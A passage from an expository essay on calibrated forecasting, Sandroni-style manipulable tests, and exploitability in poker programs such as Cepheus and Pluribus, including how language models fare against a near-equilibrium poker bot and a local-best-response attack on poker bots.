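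The forecaster has to randomise to keep this error small. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, recounts a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A rainmaker who can predict the forecast can arrange this, making every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A sentence about its own price creates the same problem. If the forecaster randomises, the rainmaker may know the probability of each forecast but cannot know which one will come up.

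### Hart's proof

Foster and Vohra had their result by 1991 but did not publish it until 1998. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". Hart suggested a simpler proof in 1995, and his later write-up also gives the number of days needed.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, though not how its random choices will turn out. Each day, the forecaster can work out the chance of rain given everything that has happened so far and announce the nearest allowed value. With N evenly spaced values, rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error.

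The rest of the error is luck. On n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by no more than ½√n. The total over all N forecasts is largest if the forecaster uses each of them equally often, on T/N days. It is then N × ½√(T/N), or ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives the average, so

expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2N) + ½√(N/T)

If T is N³, both terms equal 1/(2N), and the error is at most 1/N.

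So far, the forecaster has a good reply only if the rainmaker's strategy is known. But the game has finitely many rounds and choices, so the minimax theorem applies. If every rainmaker's strategy has a reply with an expected error of at most 1/N, then a single randomised strategy keeps the expected error within that bound against all of them. Hart notes that going from a reply for each strategy to one reply for all is usually a fallacy, just as every child having a mother doesn't imply that one person is the mother of all children.

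Reducing the average error to 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and reducing it to one point takes a million days, or about 2,700 years. We can calculate both of these waits, but no program can calculate correct deadlines for all of a logical inductor's prices. This is because a logical inductor has to deal with every efficient trader and every provable sentence, not because of a feature of belief in general.

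The proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not construct one. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) treat each of the forecaster's pure strategies as a rule that assigns a forecast to every possible history of weather. With ten allowed forecasts and only ten days, there are 10^1,023 such strategies, compared with 64 for the second player in Kuhn's poker. Some calibrated methods avoid listing all these strategies.

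### How fast the error can fall

Researchers usually state the error as a total over all T days, which makes Hart's bound T^(2/3). *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) explains that the exponent comes from a trade-off between rounding error and luck. Allowing more different forecasts reduces rounding but leaves fewer days for each one, so luck matters more. The best balance uses about T^(1/3) different forecasts.

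For over two decades, nobody improved on the exponent of 2/3. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a smaller exponent is possible but did not say how much smaller. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit figure, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Dagan and colleagues also show that no forecaster can achieve an exponent below 0.54389, even if the weather does not react to past forecasts.

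For a million days, T^(2/3) is 10,000, T^0.662942288 is about 9,500 and T^0.54389 is about 1,830. Averaged over the days, these are errors of 1, 0.95 and 0.18 percentage points. The last two figures leave out unknown constant factors, which could easily matter more than the change in exponent. The new result is therefore mainly of theoretical interest, and the large gap between the upper and lower bounds remains.

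Both bounds rely on versions of a board game that Qiao and Valiant introduced in 2021. One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. Before placing the sign, the second player may remove any minus signs to the left of the cell and any plus signs to the right. The first player wants many signs to remain at the end, and the second wants few. Each cell represents a narrow range of probabilities, and each sign represents a forecast at one end of that range, which builds up an error in one direction. Later forecasts can cancel some of these errors, and the signs that remain represent the errors that cannot be canceled. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy for the second player that leaves few enough signs to beat the old exponent, and Dai and Fishelson found a simpler and better strategy.

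The lower bound means the total error grows without limit, however well the forecaster plays, while the average error can still shrink towards zero. The best trader in hindsight may change as the game gets longer, so there may be no single trader who makes unlimited money.

### Defensive forecasting

If the opponents' orders vary continuously with the price, the forecaster does not have to randomise. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed a method for this case in 2005. The forecaster plays against a bettor called Skeptic, who starts with a dollar and announces each day how many tickets to buy at each possible price, with negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then sets the price as MarketMaker does for a single sentence, so that Skeptic either orders nothing or can only buy at a dollar or sell at zero. Skeptic therefore cannot profit on any day, whether or not it rains.

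A Skeptic who never gets richer can force the forecasts to be calibrated. Divide the dollar equally among 40 accounts and the range of prices into 20 narrow bands, with two accounts for each band. When the price falls in the band, one account buys a twentieth of a ticket for every dollar it holds, and the other sells as much. The orders taper off towards the edges of the band, which keeps them continuous. (The bands overlap slightly to cover every price.) The total never exceeds a dollar and no account can fall below zero, so no account can grow more than 40-fold. By Vovk and colleagues' calculation, this limits how far the forecasts in a band can be too low on average:

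average shortfall ≤ ln 40/(0.05 × n) + 0.05

Here n is the number of forecasts in the band, with less weight for those near its edges. When n is 1,500, each term is about 0.05, so the forecasts are at most ten percentage points too low. The selling account gives the same limit for forecasts that are too high.

Against Dawid's rainmaker, the forecasts approach 50%, just as a logical inductor's prices approach 80 cents for sentences of the form "my price is below 80 cents". Vovk and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on 1,000 random bits, and it gave almost the same forecasts as a standard rule based on past frequency. When 1,000 zeros followed, its forecasts fell fairly quickly. They rose again during a final run of 1,000 ones, after pausing around 50%.

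A tutorial by Perdomo and Recht (2025), *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describes the method as keeping a running record of past errors and choosing each forecast so that, whatever happens, the new error does not add to the old ones. One version limits the winnings of every trader whose order changes by at most one ticket for each dollar of change in price. The most such a trader can win grows only in proportion to √T, more slowly than the T^0.54389 that no forecaster can avoid when traders may treat neighbouring prices in completely different ways. So even in a game of fixed length, the size of the guaranteed loss depends on which traders take part.

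### Passing tests without knowledge

Perdomo and Recht acknowledge that some of these guarantees mean little. Their simplest example requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome. Their method then forecasts zero on the first day and repeats the previous day's outcome on every later day. After T days, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. But suppose rain counts as 1, no rain counts as 0, and the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0. The forecasts are then 0, 1, 0, 1. The forecaster is certain and wrong every day, yet the averages agree exactly after any even number of days.

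In another example, the forecaster has to name a level each day so that the outcome stays below it on, say, 90% of days. The forecaster can do this without looking at the data, by naming an impossibly high level on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

Stricter tests have the same problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a general result about them, which Foster and Vohra state with its exact conditions:

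- The test gives a verdict of pass or fail after a finite number of days, based only on the forecasts made and the outcomes observed.
- Whatever process generates the weather, someone who announces its true probabilities every day passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

Under these conditions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use a rule that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.

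For example, an ignorant forecaster can pass a one-day test with ε = 5% by saying there is a 50% chance of rain. The test cannot fail that forecast on either outcome, because it would then reject an honest expert half the time. It may fail a forecaster who says 3% and then sees rain, because this would happen to an honest expert only 3% of the time.

The proof for longer tests also uses a version of the minimax theorem. If the forecaster knew the process in advance, it could pass by reporting the process's probabilities. Choosing the process at random doesn't make the test harder, because a random mixture of processes is itself a process whose probabilities the forecaster could report. The theorem then gives the forecaster one strategy that works against every process. Keeping the test secret doesn't help the examiner much either, since a random choice among good tests is also a good test.

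*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends the result to tests that use an infinite record. The test must be a Borel function, a very broad class that includes the usual calibration tests. If the test passes true experts with probability at least 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 1 − ε as desired. The theorem assumes that each day's forecast concerns that day's outcome or a finite number of later ones.

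Some tests outside these conditions do catch ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct one that is still unlikely to reject the true process. Shmaya explains that earlier tests of this kind require the expert to give probabilities for the entire infinite future before seeing any data. He gives another test, in which the expert repeatedly forecasts a single event that no finite record can decide. A logical inductor also reprices undecided sentences every day, so these impossibility results do not automatically apply to it. But a practical examiner must reach a verdict by some deadline, and Sandroni's result holds for short-term forecasts judged that way.

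A poker player at equilibrium may also know nothing about the opponent, but has no reason to worry about it, because the strategy protects the player's chips and the player wants nothing else. People consult a forecaster to learn about the weather, and a record that an ignorant person could have produced gives them little assurance. This difference comes from the purpose of beliefs, and it remains even when the game is finite and the traders are few.

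### The reply from limits on computing power

Sandroni's ignorant forecaster may need an enormous amount of computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, describe a test that runs in linear time, so its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the record. An ignorant forecaster would have to solve computationally hard problems to fool it.

Factoring gives a simplified example of how such a test can work. The test checks whether the outcomes, read as binary digits, spell out a large number followed by its prime factors in order of size. It fails a forecaster only if they do and the forecasts, multiplied together, gave that string of factors a chance below 1%. Someone who announces the true probabilities passes at least 99% of the time, because each number has only one correct string of factors, and that string counts against them only if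 its true chance was below 1%. The examiner needs little computation to multiply the factors and confirm that they are prime.

An ignorant forecaster who could reliably pass on every sequence would have to give the correct factors of any number a chance of at least 1%. One could then factor a number by showing its digits to the forecaster and drawing the next outcomes at random from the forecasts, which would succeed about once in a hundred attempts. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, so a forecaster with modest resources should not be able to factor them this way.

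Sandroni's theorem still holds, but Fortnow and Vohra's result means that a forecaster who passes a demanding test must have either knowledge of the process or a great deal of computing power. This matters less for a logical inductor, which has to out-compute its traders in any case. When a proof can settle a mathematical claim, however, computing the answer is a way of coming to know it. A reasoner who passed by factoring the numbers would know their factors. Rain is different, because calculation can't replace observations such as barometer readings.

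### What different traders can detect

Another reply to the objection is that a richer class of traders forces the forecaster to learn. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, because it rains on half the days. Foster and Vohra use an alternating sequence like this to show that calibration does not distinguish a good forecaster from an excellent one. A trader who knows whether the day is odd or even can easily tell them apart. Against the constant forecast, the trader earns 50 cents every day by buying a ticket for 50 cents on odd days and collecting a dollar, and selling a ticket for 50 cents on even days and paying out nothing.

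The table shows how much the best trader of each kind wins per day on average, trading one ticket a day over complete cycles of the pattern. The last row uses a sequence that Foster and Vohra give to show that checking odd and even days separately is still not enough.

| Outcomes | Forecast | Always buys or always sells | Reacts only to the price | Knows odd from even days | Remembers the last two outcomes |
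|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | previous day's outcome | 0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | always 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, … | always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 cents |

In the last row, each outcome is the opposite of the one two days earlier, so a trader with a two-day memory wins every time.

Researchers have considered much longer lists of patterns. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) mentions simultaneous calibration on odd days, even days, prime-numbered days and days that follow exactly 40 days and nights of rain. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that a single forecasting scheme is eventually calibrated on every pattern in past outcomes that a computer program can check, whatever the sequence.

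This partly answers the objection from ignorance. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, a forecaster who is calibrated separately on odd and even days must end up forecasting close to 100% on odd days and close to 0% on even days. The forecaster knew nothing about the sequence at the start but has learned it by the end of the test. However, the theorem for all computable patterns doesn't limit how long this learning can take. Logical induction has the same weakness.

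If the list of patterns is finite, the total error can be limited. Perdomo and Recht give a method for combining the forecasts of N experts whose total squared error is at most ½ ln N more than the best expert's, however long the game lasts. Suppose one of 1,000 experts forecasts 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, this expert makes no errors, so the combined forecaster's total squared error stays below 3.5. A constant forecast of 50% reaches 3.5 after 14 days. Over 1,000 days, the odd-and-even trader would win $500 from the constant forecaster but less than $59 from the combined one. Having a million experts would only double the limit on the squared error, but the forecaster would have to consult all of them every day.

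A long list of patterns does not help if the record lacks the relevant information. Suppose the barometer behaves like a fair coin, and it rains exactly on the days when the barometer falls. A forecaster who ignores the barometer and always says 50% is calibrated, and no trader who sees only past weather can expect to profit, however much computing power they have. A trader who also sees the barometer earns 50 cents a day. Vovk and colleagues point out more generally that forecasters can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information. Their remedy is to let Skeptic's bets depend on that information too.

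An examiner without a barometer can sometimes use a second expert instead. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that groups days by the combination of forecasts the experts gave, then checks each expert's calibration within each group. If one expert always says 50% and another reads the barometer, the test groups together the days when the second expert says 100%. It rains on all of those days, so the first expert's 50% is plainly wrong there.

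In poker, the rules determine the possible opponents, and an equilibrium strategy is safe against all of them. For beliefs, somebody has to choose the traders, and how much an unexploited forecast proves depends on that choice. If the traders only react to the price, their failure to beat a 50% forecast of rain shows little more than that it rains on about half the days. If they also have barometers, satellite pictures and good weather models, their failure is strong evidence that nobody could have done much better.

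## Exact solution and match play in poker

If a poker game is small enough, a computer can find the opponent that would win the most against a given strategy. Bowling and colleagues used this to solve heads-up limit hold'em in 2015, and their program, Cepheus, later played older programs and thousands of people. These matches, and newer ones in larger games, help test the claim that aiming for a small worst-case loss produced excellent play.

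### Solving heads-up limit hold'em

In heads-up limit hold'em, two players each have two private cards and share up to five more. The game has four rounds of betting, with fixed bet sizes and a limit on the number of raises. It has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, compared with 12 in Kuhn's three-card poker. Merging decision points that are equivalent by symmetry, such as those that differ only by a swap of suits, leaves 1.38 × 10^13.

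No computer could list the pure strategies of such a game. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10^86 of them. Bowling and colleagues used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which two simulated players improve by playing each other repeatedly. The regret for an action is how much better it would have done than the player's actual choice. Each player adds up these regrets over all rounds so far, then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probability proportional to those totals.

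Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors throws rock and loses a chip to paper. Throwing paper would have saved the chip, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won a chip, so its regret is 2. In the next round, the player chooses throws in proportion to their regrets, so paper has probability one third and scissors two thirds. CFR applies this rule separately at every decision point, weighting each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's actions were to lead to that point.

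Under this rule, a player's average regret shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the player does about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. If both players' average regret is small, neither could gain much against the other's average strategy, so the two averages are close to an equilibrium. The method for combining experts' forecasts similarly guarantees a total error close to the best expert's. Some of the mathematics of solving poker therefore carries over to forecasting.

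Under ordinary CFR, an action that has looked bad for a long time builds up a large negative total, and the algorithm may then take many rounds to try it again. CFR+, the version that Bowling and colleagues used, resets any negative total to zero, so it tries such an action again as soon as the action proves useful.

A cluster of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each went through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days, for a total of 900 core-years. The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

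To measure this, the researchers computed a best response to each half of the strategy. The dealer wins an average of 87.7 mbb/g when playing the strategy against a perfect opponent, and 89.7 mbb/g when playing perfectly against the strategy's other half. The game's value to the dealer must lie between these figures. The strategy's exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is half the gap between them, or about 1 mbb/g, so calculating it does not require the game's exact value.

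The strategy also provides evidence on some old arguments among players. As dealer, it "limps" (calls on its first action instead of raising) only 0.06% of the time, which supports the conventional view that raising is better. It also rarely makes the last permitted raise in the first round as dealer, even with a pair of aces, whereas some strong players do so with many hands. This does not prove that those players are wrong, because other equilibria may play differently.

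### Why a thousandth of a big blind

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the guarantee applies to play from the start of a hand, so the strategy may not take full advantage of every blunder. "Essentially" means that the strategy may still be exploitable, but by so little that no one could reliably detect it from a lifetime of results.

They derive the threshold from the 70-year lifetime of 61,320,000 hands, with a standard deviation of five big blinds per hand. A normally distributed total falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its average one time in twenty, so

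threshold = 1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

or about 1 mbb/g. If the strategy's exploitability is below this, a perfect opponent has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing a lifetime of play without a profit.

The threshold depends on how much luck the game involves. Four lifetimes of hands would halve it, and a game with less luck would need a stricter threshold. It also applies only to someone who judges the strategy by its results. A computer that calculates a best response can find the weakness without playing a hand.

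### What the computation needed

The researchers needed a complete tree of the game, with every legal sequence of bets, the probability of every deal, and the exact number of chips each player wins at every ending. To check the result, they needed to compute a best response to the whole strategy. This had long seemed too hard for a game of this size, but a faster method published in 2011 made it possible.

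In poker, the payoffs are an input to the calculation. A reasoner betting on a mathematical statement has no equivalent input, because the payoff depends on whether the statement is true, which is what the reasoner is trying to find out. The poker solution shows that people can find a nearly unexploitable strategy when they know all the payoffs, but it doesn't test the standard of unexploitability when the payoffs are unknown.

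### Exploitability and match results

Before 2011, researchers mostly judged their programs by match results. Each year's best programs beat the older ones, which suggested steady progress towards perfect play. Bowling and colleagues later compared the exploitability of nine older programs with their results against Cepheus. To reduce the effect of luck, they dealt each hand twice, with the players swapping seats, and most matches had a million such pairs. Figures below are in mbb/g.

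| Program | Year | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | not computed | 74.9 ± 23.7 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
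| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g to an opponent who always raises, which is the average of the two forced bets (half a big blind and one big blind). By that standard, most of these programs were very exploitable. Polaris 2008 narrowly won a match against human professionals, but a perfect opponent would have won 235 mbb/g against it, nearly a third of what a player who always folds would lose.

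The programs rank in the same order on both measures, except for Hyperborean 2009 and CFR-BR. These two exceptions are more informative than the agreement, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the programs all came from the same university and improved in many ways over those years.

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than any earlier program in the table, but it was the most exploitable of all the programs measured. Like the others, it played the solution to an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands. Its builders solved the abstraction in separate fragments, a technique called strategy grafting. This let the program distinguish between hands much more finely, which improved its ordinary play, but fragments solved separately do not necessarily combine into a safe strategy.

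CFR-BR is the closest thing here to a controlled experiment. It used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, but its builders searched that abstraction for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the real game. This cut exploitability, the amount a program loses to a perfect opponent, by about two thirds, from 106.0 to 37.1 mbb/g. CFR-BR lost slightly more than Hyperborean 2011 did to Cepheus, an equilibrium player, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

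*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), by Provost, Ilenic and colleagues at the poker-training company GTO Wizard, helps explain why by distinguishing value mistakes from frequency mistakes. A value mistake is an action that a player should never take at equilibrium. A frequency mistake is taking a reasonable action too often or too rarely, like calling every time with the queen in Kuhn's game. An equilibrium opponent, who isn't looking for errors, profits only from value mistakes, while an opponent playing a best response also profits from frequency mistakes.

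The company's own program, GTO Wizard AI, plays close to equilibrium in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Because it plays the same way against every opponent, it wins about 646 mbb/g from a player who folds at every opportunity, when it could win 750 by always raising.

Exploitability therefore works well as a guarantee but less well as a measure of general quality. No opponent can expect to win more than 37.1 mbb/g from CFR-BR, averaged over the two seats. Some opponent could win 440.8 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2009, but that figure doesn't indicate how likely Hyperborean is to face such an opponent. The figure matters more when opponents are likely to search for weaknesses and able to find them.

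### Results against human visitors

From January 2015, visitors to a website could play 100-hand matches against Cepheus. They could also inspect its strategy, but this would have helped them little because Cepheus played so close to equilibrium. Over two years, 39,564 usernames played about 3.56 million hands and lost 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g on average.

Most of these visitors' results are weak evidence about strong play, since only 7,878 usernames finished a match. The highest scorers may also have been lucky, and people may have kept playing when ahead and quit when behind. To reduce these problems, Bowling and colleagues kept only the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, who played about half of all the hands. They divided each player's hands into two sets, used one set to sort the players into five tiers, and measured the tiers' results on the other. From the bottom tier to the top, the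 players lost 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g.

This method removes most of the luck from the ranking, but the players were still people who chose to visit the site. The top tier was the best fifth of the persistent volunteers and may have included few professionals or none. These players lost more than any of the older programs, and more than the 50 mbb/g that a professional is often said to seek from a weaker opponent.

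These losses suggest that equilibrium play is not merely defensive. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even against everyone because opponents cannot make value mistakes. In hold'em, value mistakes are so hard to avoid that Cepheus wins heavily against people without trying to exploit them.

### Three or more players

With a third player, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees anything to the player using it. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays one chip to each of the others. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two players switch to always showing heads while the third keeps choosing at random, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one chip per round.

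The other two players may not have conspired, since showing heads every time is their part in a different equilibrium, where all three show heads. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategy is still safe when the opponent plays a strategy from a different equilibrium. With three players, such a mismatch can lead to large losses.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the same problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player follows a different one, they will probably end up unevenly spaced.

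Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding an equilibrium in such games either. A poker player could look for the strategy that loses least when all the others gang up, but this would mean preparing for collusion, which the rules of poker forbid. With several opponents, someone has to decide which of their possible actions to guard against, much as someone has to choose the traders in a test of beliefs.

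Brown and Sandholm aimed to build a six-player poker program that consistently beat strong human players, rather than to find any particular game-theoretic solution.

### Pluribus

Their program, Pluribus, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. It first learned a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself using a form of CFR. To make this manageable, Brown and Sandholm merged similar hands and allowed between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Training took eight days (12,400 core-hours) on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. The exact solution of limit hold'em took over 600 times as many core-hours.

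Pluribus follows the blueprint mainly in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy for the current situation, looking a limited distance ahead. Limited lookahead is risky in a game with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who assumes that the opponent will randomise equally sees all three options as equally good, and so might always throw rock. Pluribus guards against this by letting each player in the search choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint and three versions of it that favour folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus's own strategy is lopsided, one of these will exploit it. Pluribus also calculates how it would play every hand it could hold, so that its bets do not reveal its cards.

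In the main experiment, 13 professionals, each with over $1 million in winnings, played five at a time against one copy of Pluribus. They shared $50,000 according to their results. Over 10,000 hands, after a statistical correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second experiment, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm worked, Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson had won six World Series of Poker events. Pluribus won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15.

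A two-sided 95% interval for the main result would run from about −1 to 97 mbb per hand, so that match alone leaves some doubt about the program's advantage, though the second match makes it more convincing. Brown and Sandholm observe that Pluribus won steadily throughout the 12 days of the main experiment, which suggests that the professionals didn't find a weakness. But they played fewer than 4,000 hands each on average, so they had little time to look for one.

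Pluribus weakens the argument from poker to belief, because its builders gave up the guarantee and still got excellent play. But the program keeps some of the practices behind that guarantee, such as balancing its play and allowing for opponents who change their strategies. Its success suggests that these practices are useful even without a proof, which is more relevant to a reasoner who can't hope for one.

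Brown and Sandholm also mention programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 that beat top players at first but lost to people with more experience playing against them. They suggest this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. If so, early victories can hide a weakness that more experienced opponents can exploit.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Some newer programs play games with far more hidden information than poker. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by playing 163 million games against itself. It beat Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful players in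 the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

The match gave Niemeijer a good chance to find weaknesses. He had three weeks for the 20 games, earned extra money for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. An earlier program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but its opponents were not among the best and didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, it won only 19 of 28 demonstration games and lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

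Sokota and colleagues also report an experiment that supports guarding against unexpected opponents. Ataraxos improves its moves by simulating how the game might continue, with its own trained strategy playing both sides. The search normally keeps its choices close to that strategy. The full program scored 2,218, and the program without search scored 2,095. When the program used search without this restriction, its score fell to 1,733. The search had adapted too closely to quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents did not share.

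In Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, the best program learned by ordinary trial and error against itself, with winning or losing as the only reward. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. This is evidence that superhuman play does not require computing an equilibrium explicitly. It is weaker evidence that exploitability doesn't matter, because a program that trains against itself faces an opponent that learns to exploit its mistakes.

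### Language models at the poker table

Language models are an interesting comparison because they weren't designed to play an equilibrium. Provost and colleagues had several models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. In *PokerSkill* (2026), Li, Wang and Huang then gave models a library of rules, written by expert players, that gives advice for each situation and narrows the choice of actions. The table shows some of the losses and those of Slumbot, a program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018.

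| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |
| Folds at every opportunity | 646 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Slumbot | 194 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models with their rules can compete with strong poker programs, which is true against this one opponent. But Provost and colleagues point out that matches against a fixed, near-equilibrium player detect only value mistakes, and they think the models they tested are probably highly exploitable. GPT-5.3, for example, reraised before the first shared cards only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could fold to those reraises. Like Hyperborean 2009, the models may lose modestly to an equilibrium player but much more to an opponent who studies them.

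Even the expert rules include tables of how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand, based on the experts' knowledge of equilibrium strategies, but the models don't consult a poker solver during the game.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested eight models at Leduc hold'em against four conventional programs. CFR+ beat all eight models, which they take as a sign that game-theoretic reasoning is important. But DMC, which learns by playing itself and has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, also beat all eight, and it won more chips than CFR+ from six of them. Against the weakest model, CFR+ won 114 chips, the least of the four programs, while DQN won 161. Against GPT-4.1-mini, DQN lost 60.5 chips and CFR+ won 24. Each pairing played only 100 games, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is what one would expect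 if equilibrium play is safe against everyone and not always the most profitable.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that analyzes an opponent's previous hands. In Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, it won substantially more from flawed opponents and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies. Brown and Sandholm chose not to make Pluribus adapt to its opponents, because existing methods needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits in larger games. Adapting can also create weaknesses, since an opponent may change strategy at any time.

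### Solving a slightly wrong game

All these programs had the correct rules of their game, and those that learned from self-play could simulate it as often as needed. Sokota and colleagues hope for wider use only on problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Many questions about what to believe have no such simulator.

The older limit hold'em programs give some idea of what happens when the model is inaccurate. Hyperborean 2011 played a near-equilibrium of an abstraction, computed with CFR. This strategy was close to unexploitable within the abstraction, but its exploitability in the real game was 106 mbb/g. CFR-BR shows that the lowest exploitability any strategy in the same abstraction could achieve was roughly 37 mbb/g, so about that much came from merging hands. The other 69 came from preparing for the worst opponent in the abstraction instead of the worst one in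 the real game.

Researchers could calculate these losses only because they had the rules of the full game. Someone who reasons with a simplified model of the world may face similar losses but has no complete model to measure them against.

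## Attacks on game programs too large to solve exactly

Knowing the rules of a game isn't enough to measure a program's worst case if the game is too large to search. The two-player no-limit hold'em played in research competitions has more than 10^160 decision points, so no computer can go through them all to find the opponent that wins the most against a given program.

Researchers can still look for an opponent that wins a lot against the program. The opponent's average winnings over both seats are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because the best possible opponent wins at least as much. A successful attack therefore proves that the program is weak, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

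### How local best response works

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe a cheap attack called local best response. The attacker has access to the program's strategy, so it can look up how often the program takes each action with each hand. It then plays ordinary poker against the program, as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, the attacker gives equal probability to all 1,225 pairs of cards that the program could hold, given the attacker's own two cards.
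2. Whenever the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.
3. On its own turn, the attacker calculates the average value of each available action. It assumes that the program may fold immediately afterwards, but that otherwise nobody will bet again.
4. The attacker takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

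If there is no bet to match, the value of betting is

value = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + bet) − (1 − w) × bet]

Here f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the attacker's chance of winning the hand if the program doesn't fold.

For example, suppose all the shared cards have been dealt, the pot holds 10 chips and the program has checked. The attacker's hand beats only a fifth of the hands the program could hold, so checking is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 chips. But the program would fold 70% of its hands to a 10-chip bet, including every hand the attacker beats. Betting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 chips, so the attacker bluffs.

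Because the attack looks only one action ahead, it can bet too early. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a program that always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The best reply is to wait for all the cards and go all in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. This means betting on half of all hands and winning three quarters of those bets, which earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, when later cards could still lower that chance. When they made it check or call until the last two rounds, it won 49.

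### Programs that did well in matches

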